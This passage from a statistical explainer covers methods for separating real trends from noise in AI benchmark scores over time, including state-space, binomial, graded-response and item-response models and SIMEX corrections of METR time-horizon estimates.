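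Auger-Méthé and colleagues suggest computing error bars with a parametric bootstrap. The analyst simulates many series from the fitted model, refits it to each, and takes the middle 95% of the estimates. They also cite work on animal populations which found that several counts per survey can be more useful than a longer series, and that models often estimate the trend well even when they estimate the variances poorly. A tester who only needs to know whether scores are rising may therefore get a usable answer from a model that cannot estimate persistence.

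### An AI interviewer and its human graders

State-space models can also handle a change of graders if the graders overlap. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches.

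Their method has two stages. A regression first estimates an average for each batch and a fixed effect for each reviewer. The batch averages then go into a local-level model, which is a state-space model with φ fixed at 1, so that the true score follows a random walk. The noise variances come from the first stage, so the model estimates only q. Batches scored by both reviewers share the error in the estimated gap between the reviewers, and the second stage accounts for this.

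The raw scores showed no trend, with a slope of 0.002 standard deviations a month. After the adjustment, the slope was 0.102, and the smoothed score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. The stricter reviewer had arrived just as the system improved, and the two effects cancelled out. The scores from the reviewer who was there throughout also rose, by 0.124 a month. This makes the result more convincing because that rise does not depend on the adjustment.

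The local-level model fitted less well because it assumes many small random changes, while most of the movement came in a few jumps. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed jumps of any size at three software releases and in late May, the scores were otherwise consistent with no change. A smoother that assumes small changes spreads a sudden jump over the neighbouring dates, so its curve does not reliably show when the jump happened.

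If both reviewers became more lenient at the same rate, the adjusted scores would rise just as they did, and the overlap between reviewers would not reveal the drift. The people being interviewed also changed, with the share of software jobs growing from 17% to 27% between March and May. Zhang and Esposito present a fall in complaints about interviews as independent support, since complaints do not pass through the reviewers. But the change in applicants could also explain that fall.

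### Pass counts on a hidden scale

The Kalman filter assumes normally distributed noise of known variance, which describes rare failures poorly. Some of Zhang and Esposito's batches were small or had few serious failures, and a batch with none has an estimated variance of zero. The filter would have treated such a batch as perfectly precise, so they had to set a minimum variance by hand.

A binomial model avoids this because it uses the probability of each count directly. The hidden score x is the logit of the pass probability. For a daily test with n new items and k passes, the full model is

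xₜ = μ + φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + uₜ, with uₜ normally distributed with variance q

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xₜ))

kₜ = number of passes in nₜ independent items, each with pass probability pₜ

x₀ = normally distributed with mean μ and variance q/(1 − φ²)

Neuroscientists use a version with φ = 1 to track learning in animals. *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus* applied it to mice choosing between the arms of a maze, where each trial was a single right or wrong choice. *Hippocampal Lesions Impair Rapid Learning of a Continuous Spatial Alternation Task* used this kind of model instead of a moving average because it also shows the uncertainty in the pass probability at each point.

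In the running example, a score of 50% is 0 on the logit scale, and near 50% a change of one point is about 0.04 logits. The parameters are therefore μ = 0, φ = 0.8 and q = 0.072², or 0.0052. Suppose the statistical model predicts x = 0 for today, with a standard deviation of 0.108 (2.7 points), and the tested model then passes 22 of 50 items. For each possible true score, the update multiplies how plausible that score was before the test by the probability of 22 passes at that score. The table gives both factors relative to their values at a true score of 50%.

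| Possible true score | Plausibility before the test | Probability of 22 passes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.08 | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 47% | 0.54 | 1.31 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 53% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 56% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

A true score of 44% explains the result best, but it was so implausible beforehand that it remains unlikely. The product is highest where its slope is zero:

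22 − 50p − x/0.108² = 0

The solution is x = −0.031, which corresponds to a pass probability of 49.2%. For the next day, the model predicts x = 0.8 × −0.031 = −0.025, a pass probability of 49.4%.

The Kalman filter also gave 49.2%, since 50 items at a score near 50% produce almost bell-shaped noise. The Kalman and binomial methods differ near the ends of the scale. If the prediction is 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and the model passes all 50 items, the binomial estimate rises only to 98.4%. A Kalman filter that calculated the noise from the observed score would set the noise to zero and raise its estimate to 100%.

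The binomial model has no exact filter. Software approximates one with a fine grid of possible scores, a bell curve centred on the most likely score, or random sampling. These methods take computing time, but this rarely matters for a series with one hidden score.

### Extra variation, grades and rounded percentages

Real counts can vary more than the binomial model allows, for instance when a slow server makes many items fail on the same day. A beta-binomial model lets the pass probability vary at random around pₜ, which multiplies the variance of the count by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items tested on the same day. With 50 items and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance nearly doubles and the noise rises from 7.1 to about 10 points. Counts alone cannot show whether the extra variation came from a bad server or from a real change that lasted one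 day, but several runs at different times on the same day would help. The beta-binomial model can only add noise, so for a fixed set of items, where the total already varies less than the binomial formula predicts, it overestimates the noise even more than the binomial model does.

METR's standard analysis treats repeated attempts at one task as independent. METR also tried modelling them with the same distribution, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, so that eight attempts count as about 4.7 independent ones.

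Grades from 1 to 5 need a different model, because a grade is only a range on the hidden scale. With the graded-response model, each boundary between grades has a threshold βⱼ, and the probability of a grade above j is

P(grade > j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(x − βⱼ)))

where α sets how sharply the grades separate good answers from bad ones. The probability of exactly grade j is the probability of a grade above j − 1 minus that of a grade above j. Suppose α is 1 and the four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A rise in x from 0 to 0.5 then raises the average grade by 0.38, while a rise from 2.5 to 3 raises it by only 0.15. An analyst who treats the grades as ordinary numbers would see progress slow down.

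In *Ordinal Outcome State-Space Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, Henry, Slipetz and colleagues (2024) simulated how treating grades as numbers affects estimates of persistence. Each series had two hidden states, each measured by three or six questions with three or seven possible grades. When the true persistence was 0.3 and each state had three questions, the estimates were typically about twice the true value. When it was 0.7 and each state had six questions, they were too low. Lengthening the series from 100 to 500 time points did not remove either error.

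The threshold model was nearly unbiased, but its 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true persistence only about 75% of the time. Henry and colleagues had to fix α at 1, the value they had used to generate the data, because their software had trouble estimating it. The model's advantage over the simple method would probably be smaller with real graders, whose α is unknown. The advantage also matters less for a benchmark with hundreds of varied answers, where the average grade still responds to small changes.

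Published percentages need yet another likelihood. If a test has 5,000 items and a website shows 62%, the number of passes was somewhere between about 3,075 and 3,125. The model should add up the binomial probabilities of all the counts that would have produced the published figure:

P(published score r) = Σ P(k passes), over all k that round to r

For bell-shaped noise, the equivalent is the area under the curve between r − h/2 and r + h/2. In the earlier example, a website showed 49% for six weeks and 50% for the next six, although the true score had risen by only 0.2 points. If the noise is negligible and the trend is straight, the interval method gives a wide range of possible total rises, from just above zero to 2 points, but it doesn't add a false sudden jump.

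Rounding belongs in the equation for the published score, not the hidden score, because the tested model's performance tomorrow doesn't depend on how a website rounded its score today. The time-series models of Weiß and Zhu instead base each value on a rounded function of earlier values, which suits quantities that really are whole numbers. The arcsine law covers the special case with a single threshold, where scores are recorded only as above or below average.

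### When the items change

All these statistical models assume that the test stays equally hard. Suppose an AI model passes 60% of a test's items, and the tester then replaces half of the items with ones that are one logit harder. The same AI model passes 36% of the new items, so its score falls to 48%.

Item-response models use the logistic curve described earlier, in which each item has its own difficulty and discrimination. In a time series, the AI model's ability can follow the same kind of equation as the hidden score, with persistence or a trend. Once the difficulties are known, the pass rates of 60% and 36% both give the same estimate of ability, so the false decline disappears.

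Item difficulties have to be estimated from data. If the tester replaces every item at once and tests only one model, a harder test and a worse model produce the same data. The tester can separate the two only if some items appear in both versions or at least one unchanged model is tested on both. An old open-weight model is convenient for the second option because anyone can keep a copy.

Any mistake in linking two versions affects all later scores. If each link has an error of 0.1 logits, which is about 2.5 points near a score of 50%, nine replacements produce a typical error of 0.3 logits, or 7.5 points. This accumulated error drifts over time and can look like a real trend. Keeping one group of items for the whole series avoids the build-up, provided the items do not leak into training data. A leaked item becomes easier, so testers should check whether scores on some of the old items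 rise much faster than on the rest.

An ability scale also has no natural unit. The model fits the data equally well if all the abilities and difficulties are stretched or shifted together and the discriminations are adjusted to match (*BRIDGE*, 2026). *BRIDGE* fixes the scale by tying difficulty to the time a person needs for each task, so errors in those times become errors in the scale.

A tester who adds models to a long series can either keep the old item parameters or re-estimate everything. Keeping them, as Hofmann and colleagues do when they score a new model, prevents past points from moving. Re-estimating can correct early mistakes. For example, Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. The first model to succeed on such a benchmark would get too much credit, and its estimated ability would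 fall as more results came in.

Removing items that don't distinguish between the models tested so far can hide a later change. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and dropped items on which all the models got the same result. This makes sense for comparing those models, but in a time series, failure on an item that every earlier model passed may be the first sign that a new model is less safe.

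Joint models can also make an assumption look like a finding. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a particular date. The estimated date hardly differed from Moss's prior assumption, so the data had contributed almost nothing to it. Comparing the estimates before and after adding the data is a good check for any Bayesian model.

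### Adding noise to remove it

When an analysis is too complicated for any of these corrections, the analyst can use SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which requires only the size of the noise and a program that repeats the analysis. The analyst adds extra noise to the data, observes how the result changes, and extends the pattern back to zero noise. Elorrieta and colleagues adapted SIMEX to estimate the persistence of flickering light around black holes.

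METR used SIMEX in its March 2026 note to correct for errors in task lengths. From tasks that several people had completed, it estimated that the error in the logarithm of one person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78. The error variance of the average over n successful attempts is therefore 0.78²/n. For lengths that experts had guessed, the standard deviation was 1.05. METR left the shortest tasks unchanged because it had timed them differently.

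It then created 200 new datasets at each of several noise levels. If c is the added noise variance as a multiple of the variance already there, the total is 1 + c times the original. METR recalculated the time horizons for each dataset and fitted the curve

(horizon with added noise) / (original horizon) = e^(βc)

where β is the rate at which noise lengthens the horizon. Setting c to −1 makes the total noise zero, so the corrected horizon is the original multiplied by e^(−β). For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%.

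The corrected horizon depended less on the choice of curve for the pass rate. METR also tried giving every model's curve the same steepness, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than its standard method did. SIMEX lowered the horizon from that version by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. With one very flexible curve, SIMEX failed for the 50% horizon because the curves fitted to some of the noisier datasets never crossed 50%.

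These figures average over simulations that varied widely. When METR added as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The method assumes that the errors are independent. If experts overestimated all long tasks by the same factor, adding random errors would not reveal that bias.

The choice of extrapolation curve can matter even more. In the running example, adding once and twice the original noise lowers the expected autocorrelation from 0.12 to 0.07 and 0.05. An exponential curve of the kind METR used, fitted to these values, gives about 0.2 at zero noise, while the true value is 0.8. Under the attenuation formula, one divided by the autocorrelation rises in a straight line with the added noise, and extending that line to zero noise gives exactly 0.8. The formula gives the right curve for this example, but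 nobody knows the right curve for time horizons.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mostly on what the tester has recorded besides the scores.

| Data available | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, item counts and the rounding rule | No-change simulation | Misses small changes and doesn't identify the cause |
| Long series and a known noise variance | Subtract the noise variance | Very uncertain when noise dominates |
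| Long series, noise variance unknown | State-space model, preferably Bayesian | Can mistake noise for real change, or the reverse |
| Repeated attempts on each date | State-space model with the noise variance fixed | Cannot estimate persistence if the score hardly moves |
| Pass counts on new items, especially near 0% or 100% | Binomial model on the logit scale | Overstates the noise if the items stay the same |
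| Pass counts that vary more than chance allows | Beta-binomial model | Cannot separate bad servers from real one-day changes |
| A few answers with ordered grades | Threshold model | Error bars can be too narrow |
| Published percentages only | Interval likelihood | Often leaves a wide range of possible trends |
| Several graders who overlap | Grader effects, then a local-level model | Misses a drift that all graders share |
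| Item sets that change | Item-response model with common items or unchanged models | Linking errors build up |
| A complicated analysis with errors of known size in its inputs | SIMEX | Depends on the extrapolation curve |
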